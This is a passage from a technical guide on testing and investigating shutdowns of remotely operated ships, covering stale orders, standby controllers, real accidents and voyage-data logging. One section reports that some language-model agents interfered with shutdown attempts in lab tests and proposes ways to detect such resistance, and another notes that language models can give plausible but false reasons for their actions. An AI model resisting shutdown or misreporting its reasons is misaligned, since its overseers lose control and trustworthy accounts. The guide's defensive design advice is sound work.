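| Run | Pass criteria | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Ship rejects navigation orders within 3 s; rudder responds within 10 s; shaft power reaches zero within 15 s | 1.4 s; 3.8 s; 6 s | Pass |
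| Link cut before the operator presses anything, restored after five minutes | Centre shows "unconfirmed" within 5 s; fallback begins within 35 s; bridge override meets the limits of the first run; ship discards the centre's old orders | 4 s; 31 s; bridge within limits; ship stops its engine 2 s after the link returns | Fail |
| Navigation computer frozen while ordering 10 degrees of starboard rudder | Same as the first run | 1.4 s; 4.1 s; 6 s | Pass |
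| Propulsion controller frozen at half power | Centre shows within 10 s that power has not fallen; bridge emergency stop cuts it within 15 s | 8 s; 5 s | Pass |

The second run failed because the order to stop did not expire. Repeating the first run could not have revealed this. The last run passed only because somebody was on the bridge to press the emergency stop. To sail with the bridge unattended, the company needs a remote stop that bypasses the propulsion controller, and another run to test it.

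One successful test per condition shows that the shutdown can work, but gives little evidence of how reliable it is. By the formula from the previous section, three successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 63%. The upper bound on the failure rate drops below 5% only after 59 successes without a failure. The company can run most of these tests in a laboratory, with the real controllers connected to a simulated ship, and do a smaller number at sea. As with the operators' drills, it should compare the slowest run with the time limit.

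The testers should repeat all four runs after correcting the expiry fault, because the correction is a software change. They should also repeat them after later updates to the navigation system, the communications equipment or the engine controls. The IMO lists updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability among the possible reasons for an additional survey, and the surveyor's visit is a good opportunity to press the button again.

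## Why a ship can move after it has been shut down

The coaster failed one run of its acceptance test because an old order to stop reached it after the link came back. An old order to go ahead could have started the engine in the same way. When a ship moves after a shutdown, the likely cause is something the shutdown left active, such as a queued order, another control location, a standby computer or a propeller that is still turning. A ship can also move when nothing is driving it.

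### Moving without thrust

Stopping the propeller takes away the push but not the speed. The water's resistance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it weakens as the ship slows down. If a ship takes a time *T* to lose half its initial speed *v*₀, then after a time *t*

speed = *v*₀ / (1 + *t*/*T*)

distance covered = *v*₀*T* ln(1 + *t*/*T*)

Suppose *T* is three minutes for the coaster. From 10 knots, it slows to 5 knots after three minutes and to 2.5 knots after nine. After 27 minutes, it is still moving at 1 knot and has covered 2.1 kilometres. An operator who stops the propulsion and checks five minutes later will see the ship moving at nearly 4 knots, and may think that the order failed. Wind and current can then carry the ship as long as nothing holds it.

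No software setting can prevent a ship from coasting after shutdown, so the operator needs to know the coasting distance beforehand and have an anchor, a tug or reverse thrust available. If measured shaft power is zero and the ship is losing speed through the water, the shutdown has probably worked. If the ship gains speed through the water in calm weather, something is producing thrust.

### A start order that nobody intended

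On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned US Navy boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the unmanned boat's engine started. The unmanned boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that, according to a preliminary finding, the unmanned boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

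Later accounts give more detail. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), a human participant sent the command, but the article's only quotation, from the Navy, doesn't mention a person. Reuters cites a single unnamed person with direct knowledge, who blamed a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between onboard systems and external autonomy software. This is the most specific explanation available, but it covers both this accident and a collision between two unmanned boats the following month, so it isn't clear which failure applies to which accident.

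The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) gives almost the same explanation as Reuters. It links only to DefenseScoop's report, which doesn't contain that explanation, so the entry should not count as independent confirmation. Who or what sent the command is still unknown.

The rest of the sequence of events is clearer. The boat received and accepted an order, its engine was able to start, and the propeller drove the boat forward while it was still on the towline. The Navy's wording is consistent with at least four possible senders, and most safeguards would block orders from only some of them.

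| What sent the start order | Asking for confirmation | Making orders expire | Accepting orders from one source only | Isolating the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who had selected the wrong boat | Perhaps, if the prompt names the boat | No | No | Yes |
| A person who touched a control by accident | Probably | No | No | Yes |
| Autonomy software running elsewhere | No | No | Yes, unless that software is the chosen source | Yes |
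| An earlier order that arrived late | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Isolation works in every case in the table because it doesn't depend on where the order came from. But the towed boat can't use its engine if the towline breaks, so the towing crew needs a quick way to reconnect the engine. Isolation still seems worthwhile in a harbour, where a small boat can drift for a minute or two while someone closes a switch.

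The MASS Code excludes naval craft. IMO's rule on remote and autonomous starts protects people on board who are working on machinery, so it would not have covered the captain of another boat. A company should therefore isolate propulsion before a tow as well as before maintenance.

### Old orders that arrive late or twice

Suppose the remote operator orders a speed of 6 knots just as the coaster's link drops, and the satellite modem stores the order. Two minutes later, the crew stop the propulsion because a fishing net is drifting towards the propeller. When the link returns, the modem delivers the order, the propulsion controller accepts it as valid, and the propeller starts turning and catches the net.

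An expiry time on each order breaks this chain, but only if the clocks agree. If the ship's clock runs a minute slow, a minute-old order looks new, and if it runs a minute fast, the ship rejects every order from shore, including an order to stop. Clocks do disagree in practice. MAIB's *The loss of control of product tanker Prospero* (2007) mentions that the tanker's equipment was running on four different times because the crew had not synchronised it.

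An expiry time also doesn't help if the centre repeats an old order with a new time stamp. Some control systems keep the desired speed as a standing value and resend it to any equipment that reconnects, so that all parts of the system agree. When the coaster comes back online, the centre's computer may send "6 knots" with the current time on it, even though the operator chose that speed several minutes earlier.

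This is another reason for the ship to send its status first when the link returns. The centre should then change its desired speed to match the reported status, and a person should have to act again to start the propeller. The ship can also treat a stop on board as a transfer of control to the bridge, so that it rejects anything the centre sends under the old transfer number.

The IMO Code covers parts of this problem. Under it, commands should be timely as well as authentic, and a remote operations centre's failure and recovery should not put the ship in an unsafe state. An acceptance test should therefore include restarting the centre's computers, since cutting and restoring the link may not make them resend their stored values.

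### Control at another station

A remote operator may press "stop" while the bridge has control of the coaster. The coaster then does not carry out the order, which is correct because only one location can have control at a time. Or the remote operator may stop the propulsion properly, after which an officer takes control on the bridge and orders the coaster ahead. If the centre's display doesn't show the transfer, the coaster will seem to have restarted itself.

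This kind of confusion can quickly become fatal, as it did on the US destroyer John S. McCain, a conventional warship with a full crew. Nobody had shut anything down. Early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. At 0519, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain collision human error led to loss of helm*, the commanding officer noticed the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time. He ordered a second sailor at another console, the lee helm, to take over the engines.

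While carrying out this order, a sailor also accidentally transferred the steering to the lee helm. The helmsman's wheel stopped working, and the crew believed the ship had lost its steering. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) explains that steering was available the whole time from the lee helm console.

The helmsman had been holding between one and four degrees of right rudder against the current, so even a small loss of rudder could have started a turn to port. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the crew had also separated the two throttles, which normally moved together. This led to unequal thrust. A brief order for port rudder from the emergency steering position then added to the turn. The destroyer swung into the tanker's path and they collided at 0524, five minutes after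 the commanding officer noticed the problem. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

The accounts agree well on the mechanism. Singapore's investigators, as reported in Professional Mariner's *Report cites 'sudden turn' by USS John S. McCain before fatal collision*, also point to confusion over which station had steering control and an unintended reduction in port engine power. The NTSB gave the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the ship's steering mode, a backup manual mode without a safeguard against accidental transfers, as a contributing factor.

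The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this equipment use the computer-assisted steering modes, rather than the most manual mode, except in an emergency. More generally, designers should require an action at both the giving and the receiving station before control moves, even in backup modes. They should make an exception for a station where nobody can respond.

A company might want to go further and let any station stop the propulsion, while only the station in control can start it. This would be sensible when the ship is alongside a quay, but it could be dangerous in a narrow channel, because a remote operator with out-of-date information could leave the bridge without propulsion. The company could make the permission depend on the voyage phase, as it already does for other functions.

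### Automatic restarts and standby controllers

A propulsion controller that restarts after losing power may carry out the last speed order it received, as in the earlier blackout example. If the operator cut the power to stop the ship, the ship may start moving again once the controller reboots.

A standby controller can also keep a ship moving after shutdown. It monitors a regular signal from the main controller and takes over if the signal stops. When an operator switches off the main controller, the signal stops too. After perhaps three seconds, the standby treats the main controller as failed and applies the last speed order. The propeller slows for a moment, then speeds up again.

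Both devices worked as their designers intended. IMO wants redundant systems that maintain functions when a component fails, and machinery that stays available through backup functions. In a channel, a standby that takes over within seconds may save the ship. But the standby cannot distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a failure.

One solution is to send the shutdown order to both controllers. A more robust one is to put the shutdown switch between the controllers and the engine, so that it works whichever controller is active. After a restart, a controller should order no thrust until someone has set the lever to zero and then moved it again. Prospero's emergency stop worked partly this way. It opened the main supply breakers to the propulsion but kept the steering powered, and the crew could restart only after passing control to the engine control room, cancelling the alarms and setting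 the levers to zero.

### The tanker that would not stop

Prospero nevertheless had one of the clearest recorded losses of control over propulsion. The 146-metre tanker had a single pod, a unit under the stern containing an electric motor with propellers, which drove the ship and swivelled to steer it. Each of three bridge consoles had a lever for the pod's power and direction, and there were also back-up push buttons with separate wiring.

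Shortly after midnight on 10 December 2006, the master was bringing the ship to a jetty in Milford Haven, Wales. The ship was about 100 metres from the jetty, moving at 1.2 knots with less than 10% power, when the power jumped to about 70%. The master pulled the lever back, but the power stayed up, and the bow hit the jetty. He could still steer the pod, so he used it and the bow thruster to push the ship clear. Moving control to the centre console and selecting the push buttons did not reduce the power. He ordered the crew to drop an anchor.

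The power then fell to zero for no apparent reason. While the master was working out what had happened, the power returned to 70% and drove the ship astern into two mooring structures. He regained control by passing it to the engine control room and straight back, which reset the system. Nobody was hurt.

The second surge would have looked to someone on the jetty just like a ship restarting itself, but nobody had shut the propulsion down. MAIB, which investigated with the Swedish authorities, never found the root cause. It suspects that out-of-range signals made the system automatically switch control from the lever to the push buttons. The buttons then had priority, so pulling the lever had no effect.

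The suspected changeover would explain why the lever had no effect, but not where the order for 70% power came from, and MAIB found no explanation for either surge. A changeover also doesn't readily explain why the buttons didn't work when the master tried them. It may plausibly have contributed, but this has not been established. Engineers later found loose wires at another console. The manufacturer said that these had not caused the accident, and MAIB replied, in effect, that the system must then have had other serious defects that nobody had found.

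The evidence about the alarm is stronger. A lever failure was supposed to set off a light and a sound. But the same lamps showed both normal status and alarms, the crew had dimmed them for the night, and the sound was too quiet to stand out, so the master did not know the primary controls had failed. He had learned to handle the pod in a one-week handover, without specialist training, and MAIB found that he could not use the emergency controls effectively.

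On a later sister ship, Bro Sincero, the manufacturer had removed the automatic changeover. A failed lever only raised an alarm, and the operator had to select the buttons. The controls therefore couldn't change without the operator's knowledge, which seems safer. However, seven months before Prospero's accident, Bro Sincero had hit another ship at a lock in Antwerp. Bro Sincero's master could not tell whether the pod or its position indicator was wrong, and did not try the buttons, the crash stop or the emergency shutdown.

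Neither arrangement helps an operator who doesn't know which controls are working. A better design would signal any changeover with an alarm that nobody can dim below a visible level, and would start the back-up at the power the operator last ordered. If someone had deliberately shut the ship down, the back-up would then start at zero power.

### Machinery that fails while driving the ship

Many ships control thrust by changing the angle, or pitch, of the propeller blades while the shaft keeps turning. At zero pitch there is almost no thrust, so the ship can lie alongside a quay with its propeller spinning. If the hydraulic pressure or control signal then fails, the blades may stay where they are. On some designs they move to an ahead position so that the ship can still get home, but alongside a quay the resulting thrust can break the mooring lines.

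A cut wire can also cause thrust. In one common kind of circuit, a current of 4 milliamps could mean full astern, 12 milliamps stop and 20 milliamps full ahead. A cut wire carries no current. A well-programmed controller registers that as a fault, but a badly programmed one might treat it as an order for full astern.

To keep the ship still, the crew should stop the shaft or disconnect it from the engine instead of relying on zero propeller pitch. The system should also compare the ordered pitch with the measured pitch and, in port, disconnect the drive if they differ. At sea, it may be better to keep some thrust and alert the crew, so a designer can't choose one failure position that is safe for the whole voyage.

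Water can also move machinery that the ship is no longer holding firmly. In April 2007, Prospero ran aground in the channel from St Petersburg after its pod stopped responding to steering orders. Engineers found a faulty valve block in the hydraulics. Above about six knots, the water pushed on the pod harder than the weakened steering system could resist, so the pod swivelled by itself. The company had no routine for checking the hydraulic pressure. Checking it regularly, and slowing the ship when it is low, would make this type of failure less likely.

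### A fallback response that looks like disobedience

Suppose the coaster is in a narrow channel when the remote operator orders propulsion to stop, but the link fails before the order reaches the ship. After 30 seconds, the ship enters its fallback state, which in this channel means continuing slowly to a waiting area. The operator's display has frozen, but a public ship-tracking website shows the coaster still moving and beginning to turn. To the operator, the ship appears to have overridden the order.

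The ship should report its fallback state through another channel if it can, but the company shouldn't depend on that. The centre can also display what the ship is due to do. For example, it might show that the link has been down for 90 seconds and that the coaster should now be making 4 knots towards the waiting area. If the tracking website shows the same, the operator can leave the ship alone, but a different course or speed would be a reason to worry.

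Crews on board can also fail to anticipate an automatic response, even when it stops the ship instead of driving it. On 4 November 2023, the passenger ship Spirit of Discovery was crossing the Bay of Biscay in heavy weather. Violent motion lifted its propellers out of the water, they spun too fast, and the propulsion shut itself down, according to MAIB's *Loss of propulsion in heavy weather* (2026). Nautilus Federation's *Spirit of Discovery propulsion failure highlights 'clear lessons' on safety* explains that both pods then unexpectedly "parked" at 90 degrees to the ship's heading, which made the ship harder to control. More than 100 passengers were injured and one later died.

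Prospero had two stop buttons, and one of them produced thrust. The emergency stop cut the power to the pod. The crash stop turned the pod to face astern and raised it to maximum power, to stop the ship in the shortest possible distance. Once the ship had stopped, the operator had to reduce the power by hand, or the ship would start moving backwards. The company's familiarisation checklists did not test whether officers understood the difference between the two buttons. A clearer label would help, and so would an automatic cut-off when the ship's speed reaches zero.

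### Forged orders and false positions

An intruder can start a ship's engine by sending an order that looks genuine. Authentication stops an intruder who lacks the right digital key, but not necessarily one who records a real start order and sends it again later, because the key in the recording is valid. The ship can detect a repeated order by numbering every order and refusing any number it has already used. Neither check stops an intruder who has taken over an operator's account, so the crew may have to isolate the machinery or disconnect the control centre.

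False position signals are harder to notice because they can move the ship without any order to move. Suppose the coaster has enough thrusters to hold its position, and does so as a fallback after someone shuts down the navigation system. If someone then transmits false satellite signals that make the ship appear to drift east at 0.2 knots, the position-holding system compensates by moving it west at the same speed. After ten minutes, the ship is about 60 metres west of where it started, but the chart shows it in the same place.

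If a ship uses its thrusters while holding position, its satellite position may be wrong, but it may also be countering wind or current. A better check is a different kind of measurement, such as a radar or laser range to the quay. If the range and the satellite position disagree, the system should stop relying on the satellite and alert the operator. Where a ship has no independent position source, the company should not make position holding its only fallback.

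Nobody blames an intruder in the published accounts of the accidents above, so an attack is a possibility to check when a ship moves unexpectedly, but not the obvious explanation.

### Did the software want to keep going?

In March 2007, a few months after the accident in Milford Haven, Prospero's master twice lost control of the ship while leaving a Swedish refinery port. A witness said, "The pod was living its own life". The cause was an uncalibrated spare part with the wrong software settings. Without an accurate position reference, the pod turned independently of the operator's orders.

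People understandably describe machines this way, because a machine correcting towards a target can seem to resist them. Motors drove Prospero's levers so that all of them matched the one in command. If someone moved another lever, it resisted and then went back when released. This could feel like a contest of wills, though the lever was only following a number. An automatic steering system can give the same impression when a current pushes the ship off course and the system keeps applying more rudder to bring it back. The lever and the steering system both have a target in the engineering sense, but neither needs any representation of a shutdown, let alone a preference about it.

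The possibility that a ship's software might resist being shut down is worth taking seriously, because some agents built on large language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in laboratory tests. None of the accidents described here is a documented case of ship software doing so. A proven case elsewhere would probably have attracted a lot of attention, but companies and navies don't publish everything that goes wrong in trials, so the lack of a known case isn't strong evidence that it has never happened. In the Channel Islands case, for instance, the public doesn't know what sent the command.

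Investigators would need several pieces of evidence to show that a ship's software had resisted a shutdown. The shutdown order would have to have reached the software, which would then have to have sent an order or changed a setting that kept it running. Investigators would also have to rule out a repeated message, a standby controller, a fallback rule and a person at another station. (How to tell these apart from a ship's logs is a matter for the later section on diagnosis.)

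Investigators could then run the same version of the software in a simulator, using the recorded inputs, with and without the shutdown order. If the software acts to stay running only when the order is present, its behaviour depends on the order. But a standby controller would produce the same result, since it also acts only when the main controller stops signalling. Investigators could learn more by blocking the method the software used to stay running. Software following a fixed rule would normally fail or repeat the same action. If it found a different method, and then another when that one was blocked, its behaviour would be much harder to explain as an ordinary fault. Even this result would not show whether the software wants anything in the way a person does.

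Whether software can resist a shutdown also depends on what it can access. A collision-avoidance program that can only output headings and speeds cannot disable a separate shutdown switch, whatever it was trained to achieve. But an AI agent with permission to change settings on the ship's computers might be able to alter the shutdown system itself. Companies should therefore keep the shutdown system's wiring, settings and passwords out of reach of any software it is meant to stop. This also protects against faulty updates and intruders, so it is worth doing even if resistance by ship software is very unlikely.

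## Keeping records that can explain an unexpected action

More than a year after an unmanned Navy boat in California started its engine while attached to a towline, the public still doesn't know what sent the order. Investigators of such an event have to establish who or what gave the order, on what information, and what the machinery then did. They can do this only if the ship and the remote operations centre were already recording the necessary data.

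### Working back from the rudder

Suppose the coaster's rudder goes 10 degrees to starboard without an order from the remote operator. An investigator can work backwards from the rudder. Comparing the ordered and measured rudder angles shows whether the steering gear was following an order. If it was, the investigator turns to the command log, a time-stamped record of every command with its sender, its receiver and what the receiver did with it.

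The log should identify the desk and the person or program that sent each order. If it lists the sender only as "Remote operations centre", that could mean a colleague at another desk, an automatic function or a computer that has just reconnected. The log should also include rejected orders, because a rejected order to stop may explain why a ship kept going.

If the navigation system sent the order, the investigator needs the sensor readings it used and each sensor's status. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver marked its data as invalid, which a log of positions alone would not have shown. The investigator also needs the list of objects the software detected and the manoeuvres it compared, which show whether the system turned for a real ship, a false echo or no object at all. The records also need to identify the software version, its settings and any learned model, since a supplier can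 replace the model without changing the rest of the program.

A ship may turn unexpectedly because it lost its link, changed mode or had a controller restart after a dip in power. The records should include these events, as well as alerts and who acknowledged them. They should also include recordings of the operators' screens and voices, which show what people knew. Command logs alone may not distinguish an operator who ignored a warning from one whose display had frozen, because neither gave an order.

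### What the MASS Code asks for

Under section 9.10 of the Code, systems should log data for analysing performance, failures and incidents. The company should keep the data for a set period of at least 30 days and give them to the administration and marine investigation authorities on request. Ships should have a way to protect the data on board during an incident and retrieve them afterwards. The log should be detailed enough "to restore a complete record of the MASS operations", including remote operations and automated decisions where they apply. IMO also wants remote operations centres to have tamper-proof storage for the data they use, produce, send or receive. The chapter on these centres sets no separate storage period, so it seems safest to apply the 30 days there as well.

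A "complete record" is a demanding standard, but the Code doesn't specify what the record should contain, how often to sample each value, or how closely the clocks should agree. One company could log the rudder ten times a second and another once a minute, and both could claim to have recorded "appropriate detail".

An earlier draft was more specific. IACS's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), a joint submission with Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, quotes three draft provisions on navigation records:

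- Records of the navigation system's movements and activities should match the level of those in a voyage data recorder.
- On ships without a crew, records of navigational activities should go automatically into storage both on board and at the centre, as appropriate.
- The same should apply to the time of any operation in a degraded state or any fallback response.

The co-sponsors proposed deleting all three provisions because they believed the general logging rules covered them. They saw a possible gap for the third, and in their explanation they mentioned adding the words "including entering a fallback state" to fill it. But those words don't appear in their own version of the logging rules or in the adopted version, which also omits the three provisions.

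A complete record surely includes any entry into a fallback state, so a careful company loses little from the first deletion. The second deletion may matter more, because if a crewless ship sinks and nobody recovers its recorder, investigators have only the data the centre received. A company should therefore write the three provisions into its own logging specification.

### What a voyage data recorder covers

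A voyage data recorder stores navigation data and bridge audio in protected form for accident investigators. The Code applies the SOLAS rule on these recorders to "all MASS". For conventional cargo ships, that rule starts at 3,000 gross tonnage, which excludes many 80-metre coasters. The Code presumably removes this threshold, since the sentence would otherwise add nothing, but the owner of a small ship should confirm this with the administration.

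IMO's *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012) calls for three copies of the data. A fixed capsule can survive fire, shock and deep water, and preserves its contents for at least two years after recording stops. A second capsule floats free if the ship sinks, sends out a locating signal and preserves its contents for six months. The third copy is on a drive inside the ship and is easy to download. The drive holds at least the last 30 days of data, but the capsules need to hold only the last 48 hours. If the coaster sinks three days after an odd turn, the capsules may have no record of it.

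IMO amended the standard in October 2021. *Technical Circular No. 026*, from the Indian classification society IRClass, says that recorders installed since 1 July 2022 must meet the amended version. The MASS Code's footnote cites only the original, so a buyer should ask for the amended one. The difference may be small in practice. ABS's *IMO Revised Performance Standards for EPIRBs and VDRs* (2022) lists two features of the floating capsule, six months' preservation and protection against tampering, and both were already in the 2012 text.

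The table compares what the recorder standard covers with what an investigator of the coaster's turn would need.

| Record | What an investigator needs | What the recorder standard covers |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Sender, receiver, time, and whether the receiver accepted the order | Rudder, engine and thruster orders and the control station in use, but not the sender |
| Mode and control location | Each change, and who or what caused it | Steering mode and control station |
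| Sensor inputs | Readings and the status of each sensor | Position, speed, heading, depth, radar and other ships' broadcasts, but not cameras |
| Decisions | Detected objects, compared manoeuvres and the chosen plan | Nothing specific |
| Versions | Navigation software, settings and learned models | Details of the recorder and its sensors |
| Alerts | Each alert, with who acknowledged it and when | Status of the mandatory bridge alarms |
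| Machinery | Ordered and measured values | Rudder, engine and thrusters |
| Link and power | Delays, losses, restarts and switches to standby equipment | Steering power units in use |
| People | Voices and screens on board and ashore | Bridge voices, ship's radio, and radar and chart displays |

The recorder therefore gives a good record of what the ship did but a poor one of why the software did it. The standard allows a recorder to store extra items if they don't compromise the required ones. A company could add the decision record to the capsules, where it would survive a fire that destroyed the navigation computer.

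The standard also says that nobody should be able to alter the data, as far as practical, and that the recorder should log any attempt. No computer can guarantee the "tamper-proof" storage ashore that the Code describes, so a realistic aim is to make tampering obvious. For example, each log entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing one entry breaks every later link in the chain. If the ship sends its latest code ashore every minute, even rewriting the entire log on board leaves a mismatch with the codes ashore. These checks can show only that nobody changed the log later, not that the sensor readings were correct when recorded.

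### Making the clocks agree

An investigator can't tell which of two orders came first if the clocks that timed them disagree by more than the gap between the orders. The crew of the tanker Prospero had left its equipment running on four different times, so this would have been a problem even for events minutes apart.

Under IMO's standard, the recorder takes Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) from outside the ship, normally from satellites, and uses an internal clock if that source fails. The recording should show which source was in use. This matters because a cheap clock can drift by about a second a day, so an attacker who jams the satellite signal for a week could leave the ship's log wrong by several seconds.

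The ship and the centre can check their clocks against each other by exchanging messages. Suppose the centre sends a message at time *t*₁ and the ship receives it at *t*₂, then the ship replies at *t*₃ and the centre receives the reply at *t*₄, each by its own clock. If both trips take equally long, the ship's clock is ahead by

[(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)] / 2

If *t*₁ = 10.00 seconds, *t*₂ = 12.30, *t*₃ = 12.31 and *t*₄ = 10.61, the ship's clock is an estimated 2.0 seconds ahead. The messages spent a total of 0.6 seconds travelling, so the estimate could be wrong by up to half that, 0.3 seconds, if the two trips were unequal.

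Suppose the log ashore shows an operator's order at 02:14:05.0, and the ship's log shows an order from the navigation system at 02:14:06.5. The two-second correction moves the system's order to 02:14:04.5, half a second before the operator's, although the uncorrected times suggest that the operator acted first. The half-second margin is larger than the possible error.

Correcting a clock can make logged events appear out of order. If the ship's computer sets its clock back two seconds, an event just after the correction can get an earlier time than one just before it. Each entry should therefore also have a number that only goes up, even after a restart, and the log should record every clock correction.

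### Recording through a power failure

A ship is especially likely to act unexpectedly during a blackout, which is also when its records are weakest. The voyage data recorder can run on the ship's main or emergency power. If both fail, the recorder's own battery has to keep only the bridge audio going for two hours, and then all recording stops. That makes sense on a conventional ship, where the officers' voices may be the best evidence left, but a crewless ship would have no voices on the bridge to record.

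A company can close much of this gap with a larger battery for the logging computer, its clock, the most important sensors and the network switches that connect them. If these draw 150 watts, running them for two hours takes 300 watt-hours, about what four or five laptop batteries hold. The controllers for the rudder and propeller should keep their own short logs, because they may restart before the main log does.

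A blackout can erase the last few seconds of data, which are probably the ones the investigator wants. Many computers collect data in memory and write them to disk in batches, so a system that writes every five seconds can lose up to five seconds of data. The system should write commands, mode changes and alerts to disk immediately and batch only bulky data such as video. After a restart, the log should show the last entry before the gap, the first entry after it and the order in which components started.

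### Why a generated explanation is not enough

Some systems can generate a sentence describing an action, such as "turned to starboard to keep clear of a ship 2.1 miles away". Radar pictures take up far more space than these sentences, so operators may be tempted to delete the pictures and keep only the sentences.

But if the ship was a false echo, the deleted pictures may have been the only way to find out. The explanation may also misstate the cause, because software that writes it afterwards, especially a language model, can give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice.

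If the log contains the software's inputs and outputs, an investigator can feed the inputs to the same version of the software and see whether it orders the same turn. For this to work, the log needs everything that affects the result, including the timing of the inputs and the starting value of any random numbers. The system should also save the exact image behind each significant decision, because compressed video is slightly different from the picture the software analysed. If the system uses an AI model over the internet, the supplier may have withdrawn that version by then, and the investigator may have to rely on the original outputs.

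The Code calls for software to be "transparent and explainable", which it describes mainly as people having an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. It doesn't call for a written reason for each turn. A company that wants such reasons can log them as another output, with the time and the name of the program that wrote them.

### How much storage 30 days takes

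The storage needed for thirty days is the data rate multiplied by 2,592,000 seconds. The rates below are assumptions for the coaster and its centre, and a real company should measure its own.

| Data | Assumed rate | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, modes, alerts, link and power events | 10 entries a second, 300 bytes each | 8 GB |
| Machinery and sensor readings | 200 values, 10 times a second, 16 bytes each | 83 GB |
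| Detected objects and compared manoeuvres | 20 kB, twice a second | 104 GB |
| Audio on board and ashore | 4 channels at 64 kbit/s | 83 GB |
| Operators' screens | 2 screens at 2 Mbit/s | 1.3 TB |
| Radar pictures | 2 radars, 1 MB each every 2.5 seconds | 2.1 TB |
| Cameras | 8 cameras at 4 Mbit/s | 10.4 TB |
| Total | 5.4 MB a second | about 14 TB |

One large hard drive can hold 14 TB, though a company will want at least two copies on equipment that withstands vibration and salt air. Camera footage takes up nearly three-quarters of the space. An investigator can answer most questions from the data in the first three rows, which together need only 194 GB, or 1.4% of the total.

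Treating all data alike would therefore be a mistake. The company could store a year of the data in the first three rows in 2.4 TB, which would help when a pattern emerges only after several odd turns. The last 48 hours of this data take up 13 GB, which is small enough for a capsule. The ship can also send a copy ashore as it sails, because this data needs only 0.6 Mbit/s of the satellite link, whereas camera footage would need 32 Mbit/s.

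The company could keep full video for 48 hours and one 100 kB picture per second from each camera for 30 days, which takes 2.8 TB instead of 10.4 TB. The system can also save full video around every alert and override, but this doesn't help with an action that nobody notices for three days. The company should check that the administration accepts the reduced video as part of a complete record.

### A log entry for an unexplained turn

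Automatic records don't include what the operator noticed or did away from the controls, so the operator should also write an entry soon after the event. (The next section deals with saving the automatic records before the system overwrites them.) An entry for the coaster could begin like this:

*Written at 02:31 UTC by the remote operator at desk 2. Control location: desk 2. Mode: open water, navigation system performs collision avoidance. Navigation software 4.2, model 17. Link up, delay 0.7 seconds.*

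| Time (UTC) | Observation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:06 | Ordered rudder changed from 0 to 10 degrees starboard | Machinery display |
| 02:14:10 | Measured rudder reached 10 degrees starboard | Machinery display |
| 02:14:41 | I noticed that the heading was 020; the plan was 000. I saw no planned manoeuvre and no alert | Memory; screen recording not yet checked |
| 02:14:55 | I took manual control and ordered the rudder amidships | Desk 2 command log |
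| 02:15:00 | Measured rudder reached 0 | Machinery display |
| 02:15:20 | The officer on the bridge said that nobody there had touched the controls | Telephone recording |
| Not yet known | Sender of the order at 02:14:06; objects that the navigation system had detected; orders from other desks | Records not yet checked |

The operator's ideas about the cause go in a separate part:

| Possible explanation at 02:31 | What would support it |
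|---|---|
| The navigation system turned for a false echo | An object in its list at 02:14:06 that the cameras don't show |
| Another desk sent an order to the wrong ship | A matching order in that desk's command log |
| The steering gear moved by itself (unlikely, since the rudder followed an order) | Evidence that the displayed order was wrong |

"The ship swerved to avoid traffic" is a poor entry because it presents a guess about the cause as an observation. "I saw no alert" is more accurate than "There was no alert", since one may have sounded at another desk. The officer's statement belongs among the observations only as a record of what the officer said, because it could be wrong.

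The operator shouldn't edit a log entry later, even to correct it. A correction should go underneath, with the time and the name of the person making it, so that an investigator can see what people believed at each stage. This also protects the operator, who may have overridden the system for reasons that made sense at the time but look foolish a week later.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The storage estimate suggests that the cost of disks isn't a good reason to keep incomplete records. Connecting, synchronising and testing equipment from several suppliers probably costs more. A company that has to save money should reduce video quality before it cuts the command log or the decision record.

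Privacy is a stronger objection. Conventional ships already record conversation on the bridge, but many operators will feel that recording voices and screens in an office for 30 days is surveillance by their employer. If they expect the company to search the recordings for minor mistakes, they may stop discussing their doubts aloud, which would make the watch less safe and the recording less useful. IMO's recorder standard makes the data available to both the shipowner and the administration, and describes their purpose as safety investigation. A company can hold itself to that purpose by locking the audio and screen recordings, requiring two people to open them after an incident, and logging every access. The command log can identify senders by desk and watch, with their names kept in a separate roster. National law may impose further limits.

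Some operators may come to welcome the recordings, because without them the operator is the easiest person to blame for a turn that a faulty sensor caused.

Manufacturers may want to keep their detection methods and decision rules secret, which is reasonable up to a point because investigators can learn a lot from inputs, outputs and version numbers without seeing the program. But if only the manufacturer can read the log, the investigation depends on a company with an interest in the result. The recorder standard addresses this by requiring software that converts proprietary formats into open ones. The MASS Code specifies only "an appropriate format", though under the Code software should also be auditable and traceable to those who develop, deploy or operate it. A buyer should therefore require an open format in the purchase contract and have an independent party keep a working copy of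 each software version for replaying incidents.

Access can be a problem even when the format is open. In their joint submission, IACS and the three governments suggested giving logged data to port and coastal states on request, as well as to investigators. The adopted Code leaves this out. If the coaster makes an odd turn in the neighbouring country's waters but hits nothing, that country's port inspectors have no clear claim to the log under the Code. The company should decide beforehand how it would respond if they requested it.

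A supervisor can test the records by giving someone who wasn't on watch the logs from an ordinary ten minutes of the previous week. That person should be able to say who or what ordered each change of rudder and speed, what information the order was based on, and how the machinery responded. If they struggle to reconstruct a routine turn, they will have more trouble with an unexpected one.

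## Responding to an unexplained action and reporting it

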